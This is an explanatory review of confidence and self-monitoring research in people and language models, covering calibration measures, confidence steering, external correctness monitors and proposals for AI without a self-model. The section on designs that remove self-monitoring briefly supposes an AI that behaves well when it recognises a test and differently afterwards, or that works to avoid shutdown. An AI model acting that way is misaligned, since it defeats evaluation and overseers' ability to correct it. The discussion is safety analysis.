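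In all three experiments, when people thought they had made an error, their bounds were further apart on the next trial. The distance increased by 0.26 with the moving dots, about an eighth of the average of 2.09, and by 0.11 and 0.12 in the other two experiments. The increase appeared after both correct answers and errors when these were analysed separately, so it depended on what people believed about their answer. Low confidence had a less consistent effect. Compared with high confidence, it moved the bounds apart in the first experiment, had no clear effect in the second and moved them slightly closer together in the third.

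The estimates also depend on a correction for gradual changes in alertness, which can make a run of trials slow and inaccurate without deliberate adjustment. In the experiment on numbers of dots, the effect disappeared without this correction.

When a reward depends on getting two decisions right, it makes sense to take more time over the second if the first was probably right. In *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions* (van den Berg, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2016), people judged whether dots were moving left or right, then whether a new set was moving up or down. They earned points only if both answers were right, and they got no feedback in between. When they were probably right about the first set, they took longer over the second and judged it more accurately.

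Suppose a task requires two right answers, and extra time on the second raises its chance of being right from 80% to 90%. If the first answer has a 95% chance of being right, the extra time raises the chance that both are right from 76% to 85.5%. If the first has a 55% chance, the rise is only from 44% to 49.5%, which may not be worth the time. A person who couldn't tell good first answers from bad ones would spend extra time on attempts that had already failed and hurry through attempts that could still succeed.

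The analysis used data from only three people, although each did several thousand trials. The researchers did not ask for confidence between the two decisions, because the question might have changed how people approached the second one. Instead, they estimated it from separate trials with the same difficulty and accuracy and similar reaction times. These estimates explained between 46% and 68% of the variance in the ratings people gave on such trials. For two of the three participants, estimated confidence predicted the change in the second decision better than the difficulty of the first did. For the third, difficulty predicted it slightly better.

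Desender and colleagues cite studies in which confidence had no direct influence on response inhibition (the ability to stop an action) or working memory.

### Setting reminders

Researchers can use reminders to measure how many points people lose by misjudging their memory. In a task developed by Gilbert and colleagues, people drag 25 numbered circles out of a box in order. Ten of the circles must leave by a particular side, shown by a colour that fades after two seconds. People can remember the side, or move the circle next to it straight away as a reminder. Before some rounds, they choose between earning 10 points for each of these circles using only memory and earning a smaller amount, from 1 to 9 points, using reminders.

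The 138 participants in *Intention offloading* got 62% of the special circles right from memory and 99% with reminders. For the average person, reminders were therefore worth choosing only when they earned more than about 6.3 points per circle, but people switched to them at about 3.9 points. Before the main task, participants had predicted getting only 44% right from memory. Those who underestimated themselves more also overused reminders more, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.17).

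Overusing reminders lowers scores only slightly. An average participant who switched at 3.9 points would wrongly choose reminders at rewards of 4, 5 and 6, losing about 39 of a possible 611 points (6%) over the nine rounds with a choice. In most of the other rounds, one option is so much better that even people who judge their own memory poorly choose correctly.

People's M-ratios on two visual tasks did not predict how they used reminders. This is only weak evidence that self-judgement is irrelevant to reminder use, because judging one's vision and judging one's memory may be largely separate abilities. Choosing between memory and reminders also depends on how well people expect to do over a whole round, whereas the M-ratio measures how well they tell their individual right answers from wrong ones.

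In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, Engeler and Gilbert (2020) tried to change people's use of reminders by correcting their confidence. Half of the 116 participants predicted their score before each practice round and then learned how far off they were. The control group was underconfident about its memory and the trained group was not, but both overused reminders to a similar degree. In an earlier experiment by Gilbert's group, people who had become overconfident after easy practice and praise also overused reminders. In another, advising people which option would probably earn more eliminated the overuse. People may prefer to avoid the effort of remembering, a preference that more accurate confidence would not remove.

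Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, found that the link between confidence and reminders also holds for people who came up with the strategy themselves rather than being told how to set reminders.

### Choosing which task to attempt

A more direct test is to disrupt subjects' self-judgement when they can choose between tasks. Miyamoto and colleagues did this with clouds of moving dots. Disrupting the prefrontal cortex led volunteers to take on decisions they were likely to get wrong. In monkeys, it changed which cloud they chose but not how well they judged its motion, so the effect would have been missed if the experimenters had assigned the clouds.

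These tasks still consist of single choices, each followed by one judgement. They show that disturbed self-judgement can lead to worse decisions about what to attempt, but not how such mistakes add up over a long task.

### Impaired self-judgement in longer work

There is little direct evidence on how distorted confidence affects the search for information, according to *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing*. Several studies address the question by examining differences between people. In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and could pay for clearer evidence before giving their final answer. More dogmatic people searched less when they were uncertain, although the extra evidence always pointed to the right answer.

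A little knowledge can have a similar effect. In an experiment on diagnosing diseases, reported in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026), people who had received a brief "blip" of knowledge asked for more information less often than people with none, by 15 percentage points, and less often than people with more, by 22 points. The paper attributes this to overconfidence.

Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, tested 600 people on a version of the reminder task. People with more compulsive traits were more confident in their memory relative to their performance, and they used fewer reminders relative to the best strategy. Overconfidence explained only part of the difference in reminder use. The sample as a whole overused reminders by about half a point, so a mild reduction would bring the average person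 closer to the best strategy, though the researchers warn that compulsive people may not support their memory enough.

Most of these findings concern metacognitive bias. A lasting bias is easier to work around than a loss of sensitivity. An overconfident person who learns that they tend to miss mistakes can check more often, whereas someone with no sensitivity does not know which steps to check. None of these studies separated the two by impairing sensitivity while leaving average confidence unchanged, as Maniscalco and Lau did with scrambled letters.

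The frontal patients who falsely recognised repeated words come closest to showing that poor self-judgement can make answers worse, because their answers depended partly on how they judged their own memory.

Researchers could test the prediction with existing methods. They could lower people's M-ratio with magnetic stimulation or a second task, then let them buy second looks in a chain of decisions that pays out only if every answer is right. If first answers stayed as accurate but people bought looks on the wrong trials and completed fewer chains, self-judgement would be separable from accuracy on single decisions but still necessary for doing long tasks well at a reasonable cost. If people completed just as many chains, they would probably be compensating, for example by checking more often or following a fixed routine.

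Until someone does this, "spared performance" applies only to tasks that don't depend on noticing errors. It is a poor guide to performance on long tasks, because a loss that doesn't show in single choices can add up over many steps. The size of the loss depends on how much time or effort the checks take, how reliable they are, and whether something other than the person's own confidence, such as feedback or a checklist, can prompt them.

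## Accuracy and confidence in language models

Researchers rarely know how well a patient judged their own answers before an injury. With a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, they can ask thousands of questions, change something inside the program and ask the same questions again to see whether accuracy changed along with self-judgement. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds little consensus on how to define or assess metacognition in these systems. In most of the experiments, good metacognition means only that some measure of confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

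### Three ways to get confidence from a model

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The first measure of confidence uses these probabilities. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, researchers average the logarithms of the two numbers, which corresponds to about 0.85 per token. For a question with two options, they can take the difference between the raw scores (logits) from which the model computes the two probabilities. Confidence is harder to measure in open-ended answers, where a token may have a low probability only because other wordings would do equally well.

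The second way is to ask the model. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, show the model its own answer and ask it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Models tend to use numerical scales crudely. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a study in which more than 78% of ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers.

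The third way is to train a probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers record the activations for thousands of answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a simple statistical model, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. A probe can find information that the model's own ratings leave out. But it learns from the researchers' labels, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

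A language model's confidence can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Discrimination, also called metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

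Cacioli compares two hypothetical models to show why calibration isn't enough. One always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. The other is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. Its calibration error is 0.16, but every mistake can be identified by its lower confidence.

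Real models show the same split between sensitivity and calibration. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, answered 75.5% of trivia questions correctly. Its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better than its stated confidence did (type 2 AUC of 0.76 against 0.74), but its stated confidence was better calibrated (an error of 0.13 against 0.20). Steyvers and Peters (2025) report in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that studies consistently find token probabilities more sensitive than stated confidence. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may be an exception, because much of their uncertainty lies in those steps rather than the final token.

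### Equal accuracy on two-choice tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports the best test of whether equally accurate models differ in self-judgement. Three models each classified sentences in three two-choice tasks and rated their confidence from one to five. They judged whether a sentence was positive or negative (20,000 sentences), whether it came from speech or writing (10,000), and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it (10,000).

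| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
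| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

On the first task, the three models were equally good at judging sentences, at about 95% correct, but DeepSeek's confidence reflected clearly less of the available evidence. Because there were so many trials, the estimates are precise, with 95% intervals for the M-ratio of 0.66 to 0.73 for DeepSeek and 0.82 to 0.89 for GPT-5. The difference between these two models is less than half the difference between the New York patients and healthy people on the dot task.

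It is not clear why DeepSeek did worse. Servajean and Servajean ran GPT-5 with reasoning and DeepSeek without it, which may have mattered, but Mistral had the highest M-ratio on this task. The models also used only part of the scale on the other two tasks.

The table also shows why researchers need to correct for performance. DeepSeek's type 2 AUC on the first task is higher than Mistral's on the second because the first task was easier, but DeepSeek's M-ratio is lower.

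Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models could use their own confidence strategically, instead of relying on ratings. He took this approach from animal research. He too found differences between models of similar capability, and suggests that the training models receive after learning to predict text may contribute to them.

### The dispute over meta-d′ for open-ended questions

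People mostly ask language models questions without two fixed answers. A question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has neither two stimuli nor two responses from which to calculate d′.

Some researchers compute the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli and confidence as the response. Cacioli, who used the M-ratio in an earlier version of his paper, now argues that this makes it meaningless. Both d′ and meta-d′ then measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, so their ratio stays near 1 however good that separation is. Any departure from 1 reflects the shape of the confidence distributions. In his data, the M-ratio closely followed the relative spread of confidence for wrong and right answers (a rank correlation of 0.95).

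Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-d′ whenever a task allows it, and accept that relabelling open-ended answers may break its assumptions. The two papers therefore don't conflict over two-choice tasks. They differ mainly in how much they want to salvage for the rest. Servajean and Servajean say that researchers can apply the method to relabelled answers with caution, and mention model-free alternatives. Cacioli rejects the relabelling and uses one of those alternatives, normalised metacognitive information:

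meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the confidence is known, and I(correct; confidence) is how much of this uncertainty the confidence removes. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, so H(correct) is 1 bit. If it gets 80% right when confidence is high and 20% when confidence is low, and both occur equally often, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. Confidence has removed 0.28 bits, so the measure is 0.28.

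Meta-I₂ᵣ works for any kind of question, but unlike the M-ratio, it does not compare a subject with an ideal judge of the same ability. An ideal judge that has 75% accuracy and is sure of half of its correct answers has an M-ratio of 1 but a meta-I₂ᵣ of only about 0.07. Both measures rise when a test mixes easy and hard questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that an easy task can make metacognition look better than it is. In Cacioli's data, meta-I₂ᵣ ranks the models in the same order as the type 2 AUC, so in the terms used for people, it is closer to sensitivity than to efficiency. Differences between models are easiest to interpret when their accuracy is similar.

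### Open-ended questions in four small models

Cacioli tested four open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. He measured confidence as the average token probability.

| Model | Trivia accuracy | Meta-I₂ᵣ, trivia | Meta-I₂ᵣ, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
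| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

Mistral and Llama-3-Instruct are the most closely matched pair, with trivia accuracy only 2.4 points apart, but Llama's confidence was clearly more informative on both sets of questions. Such differences matter in practice. If each model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, Llama-3-Instruct gets 82.8% right and Gemma-2 gets 80.1%, although Gemma-2 is more accurate when both answer everything.

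These results depend on a program that marks the answers. In earlier versions of the paper, the program marked 53% of one model's right answers as wrong, and 26% of another's, because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. Such errors distort the measurement of both accuracy and self-judgement, since a confident right answer can count as a confident mistake. After Cacioli corrected the program, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points and its confidence went from the most informative to the third most informative. He withdrew his earlier finding that less accurate models have more informative confidence. The corrected program still makes more mistakes for some models than for others, so small differences between models remain uncertain.

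How well models judge their own answers varies by subject, as it does in people. Science and technology was the weakest area for all four models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compares 33 frontier models on 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. One of them had a type 2 AUC of 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49, about chance, on natural science.

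### What the confidence signals represent

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind published several experiments in 2026 with designs taken from neuroscience. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), models compared the contrast, size or shape of objects in pictures. The researchers measured confidence as the difference between the logits of the two answers. As the comparisons got easier, confidence rose on correct trials and fell on errors, the same pattern that researchers look for in rats and monkeys. Four models showed this pattern in all but one combination of model and task, and two models also showed it when judging which of two cities is larger. It did not appear when models answered questions about complex, blurred scenes.

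These results fit the one-signal model of human confidence, in which the same evidence produces both the answer and the rating. The researchers also told one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to withhold its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. Across all trials, 92.2% of its answers were right, compared with 99.95% of those it chose to give. But it withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of those were right. The model was therefore good at choosing its more reliable answers, but it applied a much stricter standard than the 60% threshold.

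Stated confidence seems to involve a step beyond computing token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), token probabilities explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence, while activations at the line break directly after the answer explained 38%. This suggests that the network evaluates the finished answer before anyone asks for a rating.

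Error-detection experiments test whether this second signal can catch mistakes. A system that always gives its most probable answer and rates it by the same probabilities has only one signal, so it can't conclude that it was wrong. When researchers showed Gemma its own trivia answers, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Token probabilities did not predict which wrong answers it would reject (AUC 0.48), but stated confidence did (AUC 0.74).

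When the language model was allowed to answer again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The second-order model predicts such a gain, but the gain may have another cause. The language model picked the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable answer as a whole, and the second attempt let it process the question again.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions, rate their confidence, and then decide in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 in AUC on average. In the four models without reasoning, Kumaran statistically removed what the ratings shared with token probabilities. What was left still predicted the decision (a median AUC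 of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects willingness to stand by an answer more than an estimate of whether it is correct. However, a sincere but mistaken estimate would produce much the same result. A person who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer a high rating and also insist on it. A model's ratings and decisions may likewise share its misconceptions. The result does show that, at least in these models, stated confidence adds little information about which answers are right beyond what token probabilities provide.

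### Changes that resemble lesions

The table lists changes to language models that are comparable to damaging or stimulating a brain, and whether accuracy changed as well.

| Change | Effect on confidence | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 16 bits per weight to about 5 | Type 2 AUC differed by at most 0.04 in each subject | Known only at 16 bits (67.6%) |
| Removing attention layers from Mistral and Llama models | Worse calibration | Slightly lower |
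| Later training of Llama-3-8B into a chat model | Slightly less informative on trivia, slightly more on Natural Questions | Rose from 47.8% to 58.4% on trivia |
| More random choice of words, in four models | Nearly unchanged in three | Fell in all four |
| Changing activations after the answer in Gemma 3 27B | Stated confidence rose or fell | Could not change |
| Changing a confidence signal in Gemma 4 31B | Changed how often the model said "I don't know" | Could not change |

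Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer digits. It affects the whole network, so it is more like a general illness than a lesion. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to compressed and uncompressed versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of four subjects, the arts had the lowest M-ratio in the compressed version (0.61) and the highest in the uncompressed one (1.54), and the two versions' M-ratio rankings were unrelated. The type 2 AUC ranked the subjects identically in both. Cacioli concludes that compression changed the M-ratio but not the underlying discrimination between right and wrong answers.

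Compression may not have caused the change in M-ratios. In an earlier test of the same model, also at about 5 bits, science had the lowest M-ratio of any subject, at 0.79. On the new questions, at the same precision, it had the highest, at 1.35. The rankings changed when only the questions were different, which suggests that they are mostly noise. The quantisation study also uses the relabelled M-ratio that Cacioli rejects in the July revision, and it can't show a dissociation without accuracy at both precisions. It cites other work in which 4-bit compression increased calibration error, especially on questions where the model was already unsure.

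*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports an experiment closer to a lesion study. Researchers removed some of a model's attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between words. Calibration got worse as they removed more layers, while accuracy dropped only slightly. The paper suggests that small shifts in the logits, the model's raw scores for possible outputs, can change its confidence without changing which answer scores highest.

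Later training can also affect a model's confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training with human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because such training rewards answers that sound sure. In Cacioli's data, the chat version of Llama-3-8B knew or retrieved more answers than the base version, but its confidence was slightly less informative on one set of questions and slightly more informative on the other. Later training therefore changed this model's performance much more than its discrimination.

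A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable word. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy fell but meta-I₂ᵣ hardly changed in three of Cacioli's four models. In the fourth, Llama-3-8B-Base, confidence became more informative. These results can be explained without a separate monitor, although they look like the missing half of a double dissociation, with worse performance and intact self-judgement. When a model picks an improbable word by chance, the word's low probability also lowers the confidence measure, so the measure reflects the same noise that caused the error.

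The experiments on Gemma come closest to stimulating a particular site. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues compared activations from high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added the difference to the activations at the line break after the answer. This moved the model's stated confidence in the intended direction. Replacing the activations there with those from another question moved stated confidence towards the confidence for that question. Neither kind of change affected stated confidence when made at the position that produces the answer's first token.

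In the Gemma 4 experiment, changing a signal related to stated confidence altered whether the model gave its answer or said "I don't know". The signal works like an internal switch between "known" and "unknown". In both experiments the answer was already in the prompt, so the design prevented accuracy from changing. To show a dissociation, researchers would have to change the signal while the model was still working out its answer. Shifting confidence up or down is closer to a change in metacognitive bias than to a loss of sensitivity, much like the neurofeedback experiments in people.

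### Training models to judge themselves

If models can learn to report better confidence without losing accuracy, the two abilities must be at least partly independent. Cacioli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 651 examples that strengthened its confidence in right answers to science questions. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong science answers doubled, but meta-d′ did not improve, and all four of his planned tests failed to find an effect. A larger gap between averages doesn't make confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones if the two distributions overlap as much as before. Accuracy across all subjects also fell from 67.6% to about 65.8%. A version with gentler training kept its accuracy at 67.6%, but widened the gap only from 0.076 to 0.091.

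In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering multiple-choice questions, whether they would answer correctly. This resembles the feeling of knowing in people. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions came to follow the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they followed consistency, which is how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on one answer. Consistency is often a good guide, because a model that spreads its probabilities across several answers is probably guessing. However, it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. The training taught the models something general about their own uncertainty, but their ability to recognise confident mistakes was mostly limited to questions like those they had trained on.

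### Where the comparison with brains fails

A language model has no fixed region for confidence that could be removed the way a surgeon can remove the anterior prefrontal cortex and leave the visual cortex alone. The line break after Gemma's answer is a position in the text, and the same layers process every other position with the same weights. Wiping out the information there only partly disrupted the confidence ratings. When Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used a short prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the rating changed up to about 21% of the ratings. With a longer prompt, the same intervention had no effect, probably because the information took other routes. In Magistral, a reasoning model, the information was spread over the written reasoning.

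The answer and the confidence report can also come from the same output process. The network that writes the answer also writes the stated confidence, and in Servajean and Servajean's experiments the model gave both in response to a single prompt. Training that makes a model sound more assured can therefore change its ratings without changing any internal estimate of accuracy. Token probabilities are tied even more closely to the answer, because they determine which words the model writes. The results from Gemma suggest that some separate processing happens before the rating, but it still uses the same weights as the answer.

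Models also lack the random variation that theories of human confidence start from. A language model normally computes identical probabilities from identical input, so the researchers working with pictures had to vary irrelevant details, such as the position of the objects, to imitate this variation. Researchers usually explain a low M-ratio in people by random error between the decision and the rating. A model's low M-ratio may come partly from misjudging certain kinds of question in the same way every time. Researchers could correct this error by identifying those questions.

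## Designs that remove self-monitoring or place it outside the system

A language model has no separate part for self-monitoring that engineers could remove, so they would have to design a system that never develops it or have a separate program judge the model's answers. Those interested in leaving self-monitoring out are mainly AI safety researchers, who worry about what a capable system might do with knowledge about itself.

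*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats this knowledge as part of situational awareness, a system's ability to understand what it is, recognise its circumstances and adapt its behaviour to them. When researchers told models to reply in German if they were an AI and in English otherwise, models with this ability replied in German. When asked to describe its situation, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus inferred that it was part of a study of AI self-awareness, which the prompt had not mentioned.

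A system with a model of itself could behave well whenever it recognises a test and differently afterwards, so the test would no longer predict its behaviour in use. It could also pursue aims about itself, such as avoiding shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) distinguishes third-party from first-party knowledge. A model may know how developers evaluate language models in general without knowing that they are evaluating it now, and it needs the first-party knowledge to exploit the situation. A system without a self-model would have only third-party knowledge, which would probably make strategic behaviour during tests harder. Its behaviour could still be inconsistent, because it could learn to respond differently to questions that look like tests, as it learns any other pattern in text.

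### Proposals for leaving out the self-model

In the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argued for leaving knowledge about people out of AI systems. They wanted more research on approaches that "work well in the absence of human models". If an AI that designs a transport network has a detailed model of what people approve of, its plan may look good because it suits the people inspecting it, and their approval is then weaker evidence that the plan is good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audits.

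Their essay does not discuss self-models, so it does not directly support removing them. Its reasoning is still relevant to monitoring, because a check is more informative when the system has no model of the checker. They also admit the restriction would be hard to achieve, since even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who wrote it.

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, an essay by Steven Byrnes from the same year, proposes removing the self-model. He imagines a system that learns to predict all the data on the internet and builds a model of the world "inside which there is no concept of 'me'". It might learn from news stories that an AI project runs on a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not conclude that it is that project. To find a cure for cancer, users would ask for the most probable scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years. Byrnes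 argues that such a system could not try to manipulate people or preserve itself. A commenter agreed that it would probably be safe in this respect but doubted that anyone knows how to build it. Byrnes called the essay preliminary and later withdrew one of his examples.

The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a machine with "no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals". One part, the world model, generates theories that explain the data and gives more weight to those that are short and predict the data well. The other part, the inference machine, combines the theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

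The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't build up a picture of its situation over time. Users would leave the AI itself out of their questions where possible. Otherwise, they would ask about an imaginary world in which its output has no effect. This is meant to prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes the result. Bengio and colleagues still propose training the system to learn how much to trust its own outputs, so that it can avoid overconfident predictions and block risky actions by other AI systems.

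The newer version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), relies less on ignorance and lets its central component, the Predictor, forecast the effects of its own published answers. The design relies instead on the Predictor having "no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about", since training never rewards it for those outcomes. A separate layer of code withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of harm too much compared with giving no answer. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining a component of this kind with independent verification and controls on the whole system.

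### Whether confidence needs a self-model

Confidence in an answer differs from a model of oneself. A weather program that gives a 70% chance of rain assigns a confidence to its forecast without representing itself. A chatbot may correctly name the company that built it and still assign as much confidence to its wrong answers as to its right ones.

The experiments with patients, volunteers, monkeys and rats mostly measured confidence in single answers or choices, so even a clean dissociation between accuracy and confidence would not show that a capable system can do without a self-model. The New York patients presumably still knew who they were, but their confidence ratings on the dot task had become less informative. Scientist AI would be closer to the reverse, with informative confidence and no self-model.

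If language models rated their answers partly by what they believe about their own abilities, as people may do, removing their self-models would make their confidence less informative. Researchers can test this by asking whether a model judges its own answers better than another model does. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a similar criterion for introspection. A model with access to its own internal state should report that state better than a different model that has seen the same prompt and output.

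Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the yes-or-no replies with the models' actual results. They assumed that a model says "yes" when an underlying signal exceeds its own threshold. On factual questions, the models largely shared one signal, an estimate of the question's difficulty, and differed mainly in their thresholds.

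They also compared the models in pairs. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the confident model was barely more likely to do better. Even this small advantage disappeared after they accounted for differences in the models' overall accuracy. A Claude model's confidence therefore predicted a Gemini model's performance about as well as it predicted the Claude model's own.

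Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because models trained to reason tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could. Yes-or-no replies are a coarse measure, so the experiment may have missed finer differences in self-knowledge.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on the internal activity of three small models as each processed a question, to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. On factual questions, probes trained on another model's activity predicted this about as well as probes trained on the model's own activity for two of the three models. In mathematics, this was true of all three.

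One reason is that the models were often right and wrong about the same questions. Where they differed, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory. If so, the advantage comes from the current computation and does not require the model to represent what it is.

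An outside model can even judge a model's answers more accurately than the model itself can. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained two models of about 70 billion parameters to predict whether answers were right. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama3-70B did.

These results suggest that a model's confidence depends mostly on how hard a question looks to language models in general. A system without a self-model could probably have that kind of confidence. But this inference is indirect, because the experiments compared models with each other and did not test whether removing a model's knowledge of itself changes its confidence.

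### How much a monitor improves the answers

The simplest way to use confidence is to release the answers that seem reliable and withhold the rest. Let a be the system's accuracy, h the share of its right answers that the monitor lets through and f the share of its wrong answers that it lets through. Then

accuracy after withholding = a·h / (a·h + (1 − a)·f).

The numerator is the number of right answers that get through, and the denominator is the number of all answers that get through. The table applies the formula to a system that gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

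| Monitor | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Accuracy of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Weak (h = 0.75, f = 0.55) | 60 | 11 | 85% |
| Better (h = 0.8, f = 0.3) | 64 | 6 | 91% |

Withholding answers multiplies the odds that a released answer is right by h/f. A monitor that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones has equal h and f, so accuracy stays at 80% however many answers it withholds. The better monitor raises the odds from 4:1 to about 10.7:1.

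However, the better monitor withholds 30 answers, 16 of which were right, and someone has to handle those questions another way. Having no monitor may be more sensible if errors do little harm or people check every answer anyway. A few points of accuracy per step matter much more in a task with many dependent steps.

"No monitor" also has a limited meaning for a language model, because developers can ignore its token probabilities but can't easily remove them.

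### Monitors that read only the answer

An external monitor can judge an answer without any access to the system that wrote it. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained one on 32,419 responses from seven language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, after marking each response right or wrong. The monitor is a language model with eight billion parameters. It reads the question and up to 800 characters of the response, then estimates the probability that the response is correct. It can also use the names of the benchmark and the model that wrote the response.

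On 1,953 responses to new questions, the monitor had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence. The best simple alternative, which combined stated confidence with response length, reached 0.649. An untrained language model acting as a judge scored 0.532, close to chance, so the training mattered a great deal.

The monitor was better at separating right from wrong answers than at giving accurate probabilities. Its calibration error was 0.107, compared with 0.299 for stated confidence. But a simple statistical correction lowered the error of stated confidence to 0.034 without improving its AUC. The same split between calibration and discrimination appears when models judge themselves.

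Hayes and colleagues checked whether the monitor was only recognising hard questions. On 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others did not, it still tended to score right answers higher than wrong answers to the same question. It also did not depend much on obvious signs of doubt. Removing words such as "maybe" from the responses hardly changed its AUC, and adding them lowered it by only about 0.02.

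The monitor also worked on 13 models that it had not seen in training, with an average AUC of 0.814, but its probabilities were less reliable on these models. On four openly available ones, the calibration error was 0.259, and reducing it to 0.076 took about 100 marked examples. Performance also depended on the range of models used in training. When Hayes and colleagues trained the monitor only on the four strongest models, its AUC on unseen models was 0.649, barely better than the simple signals.

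These numbers come from benchmark questions with known answers, mostly chosen so that strong models get between 20% and 80% right. The monitor's AUC fell to 0.813 without the names of the model and benchmark, and in ordinary use there is no benchmark. An 800-character limit would also leave out most of a long report or program.

### Monitors that read internal activity

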